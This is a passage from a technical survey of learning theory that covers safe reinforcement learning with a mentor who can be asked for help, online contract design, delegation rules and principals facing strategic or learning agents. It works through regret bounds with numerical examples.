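Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answered this question in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The process they study can have infinitely many states, and nobody resets it after a mistake. They measure regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. A learner that enters a trap therefore keeps falling behind a mentor who avoided it.

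The proof uses three *reductions* to turn an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe and effective one. Each reduction uses a guarantee for an easier problem to prove one for a harder problem. Suppose there is one feature with values between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the horizon is a million rounds. The ordinary algorithm then makes at most five mistakes if it receives the mentor's action after every round.

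1. **From constant to occasional feedback.** The learner asks in about 31,600 randomly chosen rounds and updates only on those. It gets feedback in about one round in 32, so its limit on expected mistakes rises from 5 to 158.
2. **From few mistakes to avoiding catastrophe.** The learner also asks whenever it knows of no case within a distance of 0.001 in which the mentor took the proposed action. Each remaining mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, or 0.158 in all. This takes a few thousand extra questions.
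3. **From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Local generalisation now applies to the probabilities of moving between states. Since the learner never sees the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumption, including one that gives the chance of moving into any chosen set of states. The learner is therefore almost as likely as the mentor to be in a good state at any time. Its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about T × 0.158, or 158,000.

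If the mentor earns 1 a round, the learner may lose 16 per cent of the mentor's reward over a million rounds, but only half a per cent over a trillion. Both this loss, called regret, and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms, where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features. With ten features, this is about 530,000 questions in a million rounds, ignoring constants, because the learner needs examples from every region of a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of questions.

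### What each method asks of the mentor

| | Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Delegative reinforcement learning | Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Irreversible processes (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's behaviour | Almost never enters a trap; favours better actions | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | Follows a fixed rule from a known class | Follows a fixed rule from a known class |
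| Does the learner see rewards? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How the learner judges risk | Probabilities of hypotheses | Whether the mentor might take the action | Distance to earlier cases | Distance to earlier cases |
| Benchmark | Best possible rule | Best possible rule | Mentor's rule | Mentor's rule |
| Questions, ignoring logarithms | T^(2/3) | T^(1/4) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

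Kosoy's methods can make better use of a mediocre mentor. With them, a learner can approach the highest possible reward even if its mentor takes the rewarding action only one time in ten. A learner that imitates its mentor will idle if the mentor always idles, and it will have no regret because regret is measured against the mentor. However, the imitating learner does not need a list of possible environments or a mentor that is always safe. If the mentor has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon, the learner's chance of avoiding it approaches at least 90 per cent.

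### When the mentor errs or similarity misleads

Delegative reinforcement learning requires a mentor with no chance of entering a trap. Suppose the mentor in the three-action example enters it once in 1,000 decisions. Ten delegations then carry a risk of about 1 per cent. A learner that does not see the reward would delegate 10,000 times and almost certainly end up in the trap, so it needs a mentor whose fatal errors become rarer as the horizon grows. If an error causes damage only later, the learner may repeat it in the meantime, because all its hypotheses imply that the mentor's actions are safe.

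Kosoy also considers mentors who become corrupted, for example because someone manipulates or replaces them. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor must avoid corruption as if the learner would do the worst possible thing afterwards. In the same essay, Kosoy calls this requirement much too strong. The 2017 version with visible rewards allows states in which both the mentor and the reward signal are unreliable, but an uncorrupted mentor must never lead the learner into one. Kosoy calls this condition unrealistic for humans because it assumes that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe.

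A misleading expert can be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates posterior-sampling learners that use data from unreliable experts. An expert who made random mistakes gave the learner no benefit at worst, but an adversarial expert could convince the learner that it was in a different world and raise its regret above that of a learner with no expert data. A learner may be able to correct an expert's consistent errors. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for experts' answers and learns how to adjust them. But its regret bound includes the errors the learner makes before it finds the right adjustments, and after an irreversible action it may be too late to find them.

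If no mentor is available, the learner can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a procedure that abstains in unfamiliar cases and has sublinear regret when contexts come independently from a fixed distribution. But if every case is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible.

All methods based on similarity depend on recognising unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues' learner does not need to know L or how to describe a case in numbers, but it does need exact distances to earlier cases. In their example of spots on an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone will understate the difference. The learner might then act without asking, and the limit of 0.001 on the added risk would no longer hold. In the example with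 a million rounds, the guarantee allows 158 mistakes because each is nearly harmless. If the distances were wrong in 5 per cent of those cases, about eight of the mistakes could be fatal.

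## Steering a separate agent by payments and permitted options

A mentor aims to help the learner do what the principal wants, but the bank's broker works for commission and has no such aim. The bank therefore has to steer him through the terms it sets, usually without knowing his costs or tastes.

A *contract* fixes a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then takes his *best response*, the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. The problem has a *hidden action* if the principal sees only the outcome, and a *hidden type* if the principal does not know the agent's costs or preferences. The benchmark for Stackelberg regret here is the best fixed contract. The agents in this section consider only the current round, whereas *Learning to Lead*, by Wu and colleagues, studies a forward-looking agent.

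### A payment just below the threshold

Suppose a firm hires a salesman, and a sale is worth 1 to the firm. He makes a sale with probability 0.8 if he prepares and 0.2 if he doesn't, and preparing costs him 0.3. If the firm pays him s per sale, preparing raises his expected pay by 0.6s, so he prepares if s is at least 0.5. (By the usual convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.)

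| Payment per sale | Does he prepare? | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.140 |
| 0.49 | No | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.400 |
| 0.51 | Yes | 0.392 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.200 |

The firm does best by paying the salesman 0.5 per sale, which leaves it 0.4. If the firm could see whether he prepared, it could pay him 0.3 for preparing and keep 0.5. The salesman gets the difference of 0.1 because, at 0.5 per sale, he could earn that much without preparing.

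The jump at 0.5 makes learning hard because a firm that tries payments of 0, 0.30 and 0.49 sees its payoff fall with each increase and may conclude that paying more is pointless. Over 10,000 rounds, the firm loses 2,980 if it pays 0.01 too little, but only 80 if it pays 0.01 too much. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) calls overpaying the "safe" direction when the agent receives a fixed share of the reward. If the share is too large by ε, the principal loses at most about ε.

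### One agent with an unknown cost

Suppose now that the firm knows how preparing affects sales but not what it costs the salesman. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies problems of this kind, in which the agent either makes an effort or does not. If the agent's cost never changes, the paper's procedure finds it by binary search.

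The firm first tests a payment of 0.75, the highest at which it would still want him to prepare. Above that, the firm does better by paying nothing and making a sale one time in five. If he does not prepare at 0.75, the firm stops paying him. Otherwise it tests 0.375, then 0.5625, and so on, each time halving the range that contains the threshold.

The firm judges from sales whether the agent prepared. A sale is four times as likely if he did, and a failure is four times as likely if he did not. When sales and failures differ by seven, which takes about 12 rounds, the evidence favors one answer by about 16,000 to 1. Ten tests take about 120 rounds and place the threshold between 0.4995 and 0.5010. If the firm then pays the upper figure, it loses about 30 over 10,000 rounds, including the tests, out of the 4,000 that the best payment would earn.

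With more than two outcomes, it is less obvious what overpaying means. Poiani and colleagues move every payment a small fraction α of the way towards the outcome's full value to the principal, which gives the agent a share α of the principal's profit. If the estimate of the agent's cost is wrong by at most ε, he will take an action that is worse for the principal only if his share of the resulting loss is at most about ε, so the loss is at most about ε/α. The principal also loses α by giving the agent a share of the profit. Setting α = √ε makes the total loss about 2√ε, or 0.02 a round if ε is 0.0001.

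The regret of this procedure is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no procedure can guarantee a better rate. The salesman is an easy case because preparing has a large effect. If preparing raised the chance of a sale by only δ, each test would take about 1/δ² rounds and lose about δ per round, or 1/δ in total. With δ = 0.01, the total loss per test is about 100, which equals √T when T = 10,000. If δ is smaller, the firm can pay nothing and lose less than 100 over those 10,000 rounds.

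### A different agent every round

Halving no longer works if a new salesman with a different cost arrives each day, because the firm learns nothing about the next salesman by testing the current one. Poiani and colleagues let an adversary choose the sequence of costs, and compare the firm's results with those of the best single contract for the whole sequence. The lowest possible regret is then of order T^(2/3), and the rate is no better if the costs are independent draws from a fixed continuous distribution.

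The procedure treats each contract on a finite list as an action in a bandit problem. To choose the list, it first reduces every contract to one number, the gap between the agent's expected pay with effort and without it. The agent makes the effort if this gap is at least his cost of effort. For each gap, a linear program finds the cheapest contract that produces it.

Poiani and colleagues space the contracts so that each costs the principal ε more than the last when the agent works. Spacing the gaps evenly would be worse because a small increase in the gap can be expensive. If preparing raised the chance of a sale only from 0.79 to 0.80, widening the gap by 0.001 would mean paying 0.1 more per sale, at an expected cost of 0.08. If the best contract falls between two on the list, everyone who would work under it would also work under the more expensive of the two, which costs at most ε more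 than the best contract.

The list has about 1/ε contracts, so the bandit procedure's regret against the best of them is of order √(T/ε). Rounding up adds at most εT to the regret. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that gives about 100 contracts and a regret of order 10,000, however many outcomes a contract distinguishes.

### More outcomes and more actions

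When the agent may have any number of actions and the principal does not know their effects, learning a good contract takes much longer as the number of outcomes grows. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that the best possible regret over T rounds with m outcomes is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For two outcomes, this improves the best earlier bound from order T^(4/5) to T^(2/3). A firm that grades performance more finely may be able to write a better contract, but it will need more rounds to find it. Ignoring constants, the principal needs a million rounds to reduce its average regret per round to 0.01 with two outcomes, 100 million with three, and 10²² with ten.

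With several outcomes, raising one payment can draw the agent to an action that is worse for the principal, so no single direction of adjustment is safe. A grid of payments may also narrowly miss the best contract and leave the principal with much less. Ai and colleagues instead use a grid of targets for the payment plus the agent's response. In the salesman's case, this is the payment per sale plus the probability of a sale, a sum that jumps from just under 0.7 to 1.3 at the threshold.

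For each target, a separate routine adjusts the payment after every outcome until the sum matches the target on average. With a target of 1.31, the payment settles at 0.51 and the routine earns 0.392 a round. With a target of 1.29, the payment fluctuates around 0.50, a sale occurs 79 per cent of the time, and the routine earns about 0.395 a round. An error of 0.01 in the target, in either direction, therefore lowers earnings per round by less than 0.01, whereas the same error in the payment could lower them by 0.30. An upper confidence bound procedure then chooses among the routines.

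The principal can also use only *linear contracts*, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. The best achievable regret is then of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes, but that regret is measured against the best linear contract, which may be worse than the best contract overall. Dütting and colleagues give an example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. The best linear contract leaves the principal 3, while a contract that pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise leaves it 3.5. With rewards scaled so that the highest is 1, the difference is about 0.07 a round. Ignoring constants, the linear contract's faster learning outweighs this loss for roughly the first 2,000 rounds.

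### When overpaying is not safe

A payment meant for one type of agent can attract another. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can read as a shop with three products, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the shop. Without discounts, 40 per cent of customers choose the third product and the rest choose the second. Customers who would choose the third product switch to the first if it is discounted by at least Δ, while the others switch only if the discount exceeds Δ. The shop knows only that Δ is between 0.70 and 0.71.

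Suppose Δ is 0.70. A discount of exactly 0.70 wins over the first group and does not change what the second group does, so the shop earns 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42 per customer. A slightly smaller discount wins over nobody and earns 0.30. A slightly larger one wins over everybody and also earns about 0.30. To earn 0.42, the shop would have to find Δ exactly, so every procedure has linear regret for some value of Δ.

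The example depends on a rule that the shop may discount only one product at a time. If the shop also took 0.02 off the second product, any discount between 0.70 and 0.72 on the first would separate the groups and earn at least 0.40.

Liu and colleagues identify two cases where a single discount is enough for sublinear regret, even if an adversary chooses the order of arrivals. In the first, the principal knows how each of K types would respond to any offer, but not which type has arrived. With N products, regret is at most on the order of min(√(KT log N), K√T), up to logarithmic factors. In the second, the principal does not know the responses, but a small change in the discount changes the probability of each choice only slightly. Regret is of order (LN)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where L measures how quickly the probabilities can change.

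### When another option hides the answer

Learning is usually much easier when the principal sees the agent's action. If the problem is also the same every round, regret under linear contracts can be as low as log log T after T rounds, which is below 3 when T is a million. The same rate holds for a seller whose products vary from round to round, as long as each buyer can only accept or refuse.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, show that this rate can't be achieved with a third action. In their model, the cost of each action depends on observable features through unknown weights, and an adversary picks the features. With three actions and two features, every procedure can have regret of at least order T^(1/4) over T rounds, which is about 32 for a million rounds and 1,000 for a trillion.

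They trace the difficulty to *contextual action degeneracy*. Suppose a new sales method brings in 0.85 on average and costs the salesman somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. If his only alternative is to do nothing, the firm can offer him 47 per cent of the revenue and learn whether the cost is above or below 0.4 from whether he uses the method. Suppose there is also a standard method that brings in 0.80 at a cost of 0.3. The new method adds only 0.05 to revenue, so even if he kept all the revenue, he would switch only if the new method cost him 0.35 or less. He would stay with the standard method whether the cost was 0.36 or 0.5, so the firm cannot tell which it is.

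This ignorance is harmless while the standard method is available, but the firm will lose money if the next case requires the new one. The adversary's power is limited because a standard method good enough to hide the new one also gives the firm a profitable fallback.

Feng and colleagues' procedure finds the weights most favourable to the principal among those that fit the record. It then calculates the best contract for those weights and gives the agent a slightly larger share than that contract specifies. With two features and unknown costs, its regret is at most of order T^(4/5), an upper bound that is still far above the lower bound.

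### Inferring the agent's tastes

In many cases the principal sees what the agent chooses but not what the agent gains from it. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the example of a healthcare provider that pays patients to take their medication. If a patient skips it when offered a bonus of 0.3 but takes it when offered 0.4, then without a bonus, taking it is worth between 0.3 and 0.4 less to him than skipping it. The provider learns from the patient's choices much as the resident learned from the attending physician's picks, and again the choices reveal only differences in value. But the provider also sets the bonuses, and so decides which comparisons the patient faces.

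Dogan and colleagues estimate the agent's average reward from each action by finding the values that best fit the record of bonuses and choices. Their method has to tolerate some choices that do not fit, because the agent is still learning his own rewards. The principal mostly offers the bonus that looks best under these estimates, but in some rounds uses a bonus to steer the agent to another action and improve the estimates.

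A principal that buys information also has to make honest reporting the agent's most profitable choice. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a portfolio manager who hires an analyst. The analyst chooses how hard to work and reports a probability that a stock will rise. The manager can pay him by a *proper scoring rule*, under which he expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes. For example, the payment could be 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the stock rises and 0 if it falls. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 0.79 if he reports 0.7, and 0.75 if he reports 0.9.

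The manager does not know what each level of effort costs the analyst or how good his information will be. Chen and colleagues' procedure chooses a level using an upper confidence bound on the profit from each. The payments based on this optimistic estimate may be too low to induce the chosen effort, so the procedure corrects them until, with high probability, the analyst prefers that level. Regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It grows with the number of effort levels and the number of possible observations, but not with the number of possible market states.

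### What a menu reveals

A principal can also offer several contracts at once and learn from which one the agent picks. *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023) begins with a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. If she posts one price at a time, he can only accept or refuse, so she needs about ten rounds to find his value among 1,000 possibilities. If she instead lets him buy any fraction x of the good for x²/2, she learns his value exactly in one round. A buyer who values the whole good at 0.6 gains 0.6x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 0.6, so the fraction he buys equals his value.

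For contracts, Han and colleagues use a menu of all the contracts within a small distance of a central one, close enough that no type of agent would change his action. Suppose the central contract pays 0.70 for a sale and 0.10 for no sale, and the distance is 0.05. A salesman who expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time picks payments of about 0.749 and 0.112. One who expects to succeed 60 per cent of the time puts more weight on failure and picks about 0.742 and 0.128, so the firm can tell the two apart before either has made a sale.

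If there are finitely many types and no two have the same outcome probabilities for the same action, one such menu is enough to identify the agent's type. In one leader–follower game, this takes a single round with a menu, but a principal that commits to one strategy at a time needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of its actions.

But the menu does not separate agents who differ only in cost. Suppose two salesmen both prepare and have the same chance of a sale, but preparing costs one 0.1 and the other 0.3. They pick the same contract, because each bears his cost whichever contract he picks. The firm in the earlier example would therefore still need its ten tests. Han and colleagues also count only the rounds needed to identify the agent, and leave open how to earn the most while using menus.

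### Steering without payments

Some principals cannot pay for results but can restrict what the agent may do. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) considers a school that wants better students to get higher grades. Only the teacher sees the students' work, and she may be too generous, too harsh or biased in some more complicated way. The school can fix how many of each grade she gives and let her decide who gets which.

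Suppose two students deserve 3.6 and 2.6 by the school's standard, and the teacher has to give one a 4 and the other a 2. She thinks each deserves b points more than the school's standard implies, and her loss from each grade is the square of its error by her own standard. Giving the better student the lower grade would raise her total loss by 4, whatever b is. Her generosity changes the grades she would like to give but not her ranking of the students. Frankel uses the term *aligned delegation* for rules under which every type of agent behaves as if she shared the principal's preferences.

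If the school knows only that the teacher, like the school, prefers higher grades for better students, no rule does better against the worst type of teacher than fixing the number of each grade. Some teachers might care almost entirely about giving high grades, or low ones, and would use any freedom over the numbers to do so, whatever their students deserved. Bonuses would not help in the worst case either, because a teacher might care so much about grading that a bonus has no effect, or so little that only the bonus matters.

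The principal can allow more freedom if it knows more about the bias:

| What the principal knows | Best rule against the worst type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer higher actions in better cases | Ranking | The top 10 per cent get an A, the next 15 per cent an A− |
| Both dislike errors in proportion to their square, and decisions come one at a time | Sequential quota | A supervisor uses each bonus on a fixed list once |
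| The bias is also the same for every decision | Budget | A teacher may give any grades that average 3.0 |
| The bias may also stretch or compress the scale | Fixed mean and variance | The spread of grades is fixed as well as the average |

A budget is a poor choice for a teacher who likes moderate grades, since she could meet it by giving everyone a B.

A fixed quota for each grade does not adjust to how good a particular class is. If each student has a 10 per cent chance of deserving an A, the number who deserve one in a class of 20 typically differs from two by about 1.3, or 7 per cent of the class. Among 2,000 students the typical difference is about 13, or less than 1 per cent. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds a similar benefit from scale for caps that counter the agent's bias and let the agent raise one action if she lowers another. With many independent decisions,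 the principal does almost as well under these caps as if the agent shared the principal's aims.

Adding more students does not correct a wrong quota. If 20 per cent of students deserve an A and the school allows only 10 per cent, a tenth of all students get too low a grade. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) bound the errors that result when a quota's designer misjudges the distribution. The school cannot discover its mistake from the rankings alone, because a ranking does not show whether the class is strong or weak.

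A principal with only one decision to delegate cannot rely on averages. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the set of permitted actions, possibly chosen at random, that minimises the principal's worst-case regret. The principal needs to know only the largest possible bias, because an agent with a smaller bias in the same direction never picks a worse action for the principal from the same set. For example, a hospital might permit doses of 2 mg and 6 mg when the right dose is 3 mg. A doctor who wants to give 0.5 mg too much picks 2 mg, which is 1 mg off, while one who wants to give 2 mg too much picks 6 mg, which is 3 mg off.

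### Learning which proposals to allow

A principal can also learn what to permit by seeing what the agent proposes. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) studies a client who hires through an online labour platform. The platform knows its workers but prefers those who earn it the most money. The client sets a minimum quality, the platform proposes the qualifying worker it prefers, and the client learns how good that worker is.

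Suppose the platform has three workers, worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 to the client, and earns most from the worst and least from the best. When the client sets no minimum, the platform proposes the worker worth 0.3. She then asks for someone better than 0.3 and gets the second worker, asks for better than 0.6 and gets the third, and asks for better than 0.8 and gets nobody. She now knows the best worker and sets the minimum at 0.8 from then on. Her total regret is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.5, however long she continues.

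With K workers, this method's regret is at most of order K. If K is large, the client can instead use a pricing method whose regret is of order log log T. A seller loses the whole sale by asking slightly too much, but only the difference by asking slightly too little. The same is true of the client, since a minimum of 0.79 still gets her the best worker but 0.81 gets her nobody. So she should err towards asking too little, whereas the firm with the salesman should err towards paying too much.

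If the workers' quality varies at random from day to day, a high minimum gets a better worker on some days and none on others. For this case, Hajiaghayi and colleagues measure the client's regret against the best fixed eligibility rule. Over T rounds, they run an upper confidence bound procedure on about (T/log T)^(1/4) evenly spaced minimums, or about 16 when T is a million. Regret is of order √(T log T), provided that the client's expected payoff has a single, rounded peak as the minimum rises. The guarantee also requires the platform to propose its favourite eligible worker every time. A platform that looked ahead might instead hide its best workers to keep the client's minimum low.

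## When the agent learns or acts strategically

The firm's binary search for the salesman's cost works only if he ignores how his response to each test payment affects later payments. As before, he gains by preparing at any payment above 0.5 per sale. But suppose he looks ahead and prepares at the first test payment, 0.75, but not at any lower one. The firm then concludes that his cost is high and settles on about 0.75. Not preparing in eight tests costs him about 12, but it then earns him an extra 0.2 a round for the remaining 9,880 rounds, or almost 2,000, at the firm's expense.

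The firm can also exploit the salesman if he learns from experience, because he may keep working for some time after good terms end. A guarantee that assumes a best response to the current contract fails in both cases.

### An agent who follows past averages

Suppose the salesman keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him and takes the action with the higher total. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study such agents, which they call *mean-based*, in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*. Several common learning algorithms are mean-based because they rarely choose an action whose total is clearly lower.

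The firm pays the salesman 0.8 per sale for 100 rounds. Each round, preparing earns him 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 on average, while not preparing earns him 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so preparing builds up a lead of 18 in total payoff. When the firm then stops paying, preparing loses him 0.3 a round, but he keeps doing it for about 60 rounds, until the lead is gone.

The firm earns 0.16 a round while it pays and 0.8 a round while the salesman works for nothing. Over 160 rounds it earns 64, or 0.40 a round, exactly what it would have earned by paying 0.5 throughout. This is because he prepares only as long as the average offer so far is at least 0.5, and the firm's average payoff from a prepared salesman depends only on that average. Once he stops preparing, the firm earns at most 0.2 a round. With two actions, therefore, no sequence of payments beats the best fixed payment.

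A third action can create a gain. In an example from Guruganesh and colleagues, no effort costs the agent nothing and never succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The principal can get moderate effort by paying 1/3 per success or full effort by paying 2/3. Either way, it keeps 1/3 a round on average.

Suppose instead that the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and nothing for the next 600. The agent makes full effort in the first half. At the switch, his totals for moderate and full effort are both about 100. The total for full effort then falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by 1/6, so he makes moderate effort until the end. The principal earns about 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, for a total of 500. The best fixed contract would have earned it 400.

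Guruganesh and colleagues prove that offering one contract and then paying nothing is the principal's best plan if the project can only succeed or fail, or if the principal uses only linear contracts. The agent's average payoff over the whole run is what he would get under the average contract, so he also gains if that average is more generous than the best fixed contract. This can happen when the best fixed contract induces very little effort. In one family of cases with n actions, the changing contract raises the two parties' combined payoff by a factor of order n and the agent's own payoff by a factor of order log n.

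The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. In the example, it is no better off than under a fixed contract if the relationship ends after 600 rounds. If the relationship continues past 1,200 rounds, the principal can pay 1/3 per success and earn 1/3 a round, but its lead of 100 becomes a shrinking share of the total. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

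### Regret and swap regret

The agent in the three-action example has no regret in the usual sense, even though he worked for nothing in half of the rounds. The table gives his payoff under five plans:

| Plan | First 600 rounds | Last 600 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort throughout | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Full effort throughout | +100 | −300 | −200 |
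| What he did: full, then moderate | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| The same, with no effort in place of moderate | +100 | 0 | +100 |

No single action would have earned him more than he got. But he would have earned 100 more by replacing moderate effort with no effort wherever he chose it. Let v(x, a) be his payoff from action a under terms x. The two measures are

external regret = max over actions a of Σ [ v(x_t, a) − v(x_t, a_t) ],

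swap regret = max over replacement rules d of Σ [ v(x_t, d(a_t)) − v(x_t, a_t) ],

where a_t is the action he took in round t and d assigns a replacement to each action. A *no-regret* procedure keeps external regret sublinear whatever terms the principal offers, and a *no-swap-regret* procedure does the same for swap regret. If the principal also sends signals, the replacements may depend on the signal.

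Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, use these measures to bound the principal's payoff. Let U\* be the principal's payoff per round from the best fixed strategy when the agent always best-responds. Against a no-regret agent, the principal can secure at least U\* minus a term of order √(regret/T). Against a no-swap-regret agent, the principal cannot get more than U\* plus a term of order (swap regret)/T, even by knowing the agent's algorithm and changing the terms every round.

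To secure the lower figure, the principal offers the same terms in every round. The agent's average loss per round from not choosing a best response is then at most his regret divided by T. The square root arises because the principal must pay extra to make mistakes rare. Suppose the salesman's regret may reach 100 over 10,000 rounds. At a payment of 0.5 he is indifferent, so he could hold back in every round without any regret. At 0.58, each round of holding back costs him 0.048, so he can do it in at most about 2,080 rounds, and the firm earns at least 0.28 a round. If his regret could reach only 1, the firm could choose a smaller margin, and its shortfall from 0.40 would fall from about 0.12 to 0.013, about a tenth as much.

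To derive the upper limit, Lin and Chen group the rounds by the action the agent took. If his swap regret is low, each action is close to a best response to the average terms in its group. The whole sequence is then worth little more to the principal than a mixture of fixed contracts. In the three-action example, the rounds of moderate effort paid zero on average, so a no-swap-regret agent would soon have stopped working. For the salesman, with payments of at most 1, the firm's extra payoff per round is at most 3.3 times his average swap regret. A total swap regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would let the firm earn at most 0.433 a round.

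An agent who protects himself this way can still end up worse off. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that when a changing contract would benefit both sides, a no-swap-regret agent gives up his share of the benefit. Lin and Chen's upper limit also holds only if the agent has no private information.

### Learning without a common prior

These results assume that the principal knows enough about the world to calculate its best strategy. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen) lets both sides learn. In its running example, a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the result and decides whether to approve the drug. The company wants as many approvals as possible, while the regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones.

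If the company and the regulator both know that one drug in three is good, the company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and two thirds of all drugs reach the market. A fully accurate trial would get only one third approved. Economists call the assumption that both sides start from the same known probabilities a *common prior*.

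Camara and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any sequence of good and bad drugs. In each round, their mechanism uses the record of earlier drugs to make a calibrated forecast of the next drug's quality. It then picks the trial that works best if the forecast is right, allowing for small mistakes by the regulator. If the forecast gives a drug a one-third chance of being good, the trial might recommend 40 per cent of bad drugs instead of half. A recommended drug then has a 56 per cent chance of being good, so the regulator has a definite reason to approve it, and approves 60 per cent of drugs overall.

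The trials depend on the quality of past drugs, which both sides eventually learn, and never on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator therefore cannot make trials more informative by rejecting good drugs.

An agent who knows more than the principal raises a further difficulty. A regulator who can spot good drugs unaided might use that ability only after certain trials and still have no regret in the usual sense. One early mistake by the company could then permanently change the regulator's behaviour. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can succeed if it assumes only ordinary no-regret behaviour. They instead assume that the agent has low *counterfactual internal regret*. This measure compares the agent's choices with the best use of everything its behaviour would reveal under any of the principal's policies, so an agent with low regret must use its information fully and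 consistently.

If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average regret against the best fixed trial tends to zero. The comparison allows for how the regulator would have responded to that trial. If the regulator knows more, some regret remains, because the company has to guard against whatever the regulator might know. The company could reduce this regret by learning from past approvals, but the regulator might then pretend to know less than it does.

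Convergence can be extremely slow. With two levels of quality and a regulator who makes no mistakes, the bound on average regret is of order T^(−1/24) at best. Ignoring constants, the bound would fall to 0.1 only after 10²⁴ drugs. The method also requires learning the true quality of rejected drugs.

### Agents who experiment

In many markets the agent is still learning what he likes. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an online shop that offers discounts to a returning customer. He usually buys the product with the highest sum of discount and average satisfaction so far, but occasionally tries another. The shop sees what he buys but not how satisfied he is. If his average for one product is 0.2 below that of his favourite, a discount just above 0.2 will persuade him to buy it, but one bad experience with that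 product may raise the discount he needs.

When the customer never experiments, the shop's procedure has regret of order √(KT log(KT)) for K products. It searches for the smallest discount that gets the customer to buy each product, and gradually phases out the worst products. It doesn't phase them out completely, because a few more purchases of them make later searches more accurate. Regret is measured against a shop that always knows the smallest sufficient discount for the customer's current averages.

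When a customer experiments, a single purchase is unreliable evidence that a discount was large enough. Liu and Ratliff therefore repeat each search, test the resulting discounts, and use medians to decide which products to keep. If each of 11 searches has a 10 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent, the median is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. Regret rises to order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For a customer who already knows his own tastes but sometimes experiments, they lower an earlier regret bound from order T^(11/12) to √T. Over a million rounds, T^(11/12) is about 316,000 and √T is 1,000.

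This protects the shop only from accidental misinformation. The analysis assumes the customer experiments less and less often, at a known rate. A customer who deliberately turned down small discounts to get larger ones would break that assumption, as the forward-looking salesman did.

### Waiting before using the answers

If an agent discounts the future, the principal can remove most of the agent's incentive to mislead it by waiting before using what the agent reveals. Wu and colleagues use such a delay in *Learning to Lead*, where the agent reports a private type in each round and takes a hidden action.

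Suppose the salesman values each round at 0.9 times the one before. If holding back this round earned him an extra 0.2 in every later round, the extra pay would be worth 1.8 to him now. At a test payment of 0.5625, holding back costs him 0.0375, so he would hold back. If the firm waits 100 rounds before it uses the result, the same extra pay is worth about 0.00005 now, so he does better by preparing.

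In general, let γ be the agent's discount factor, B the largest possible reward and ℓ the number of rounds the principal waits. Wu and colleagues show that the agent's report and action must each come within

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

of his best choice for the current round. For B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a wait of 100 rounds makes this about 0.0005. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 would require a wait of about 1,280 rounds. If he did not discount at all, waiting would not help. During the wait the principal either repeats its latest mechanism or acts at random.

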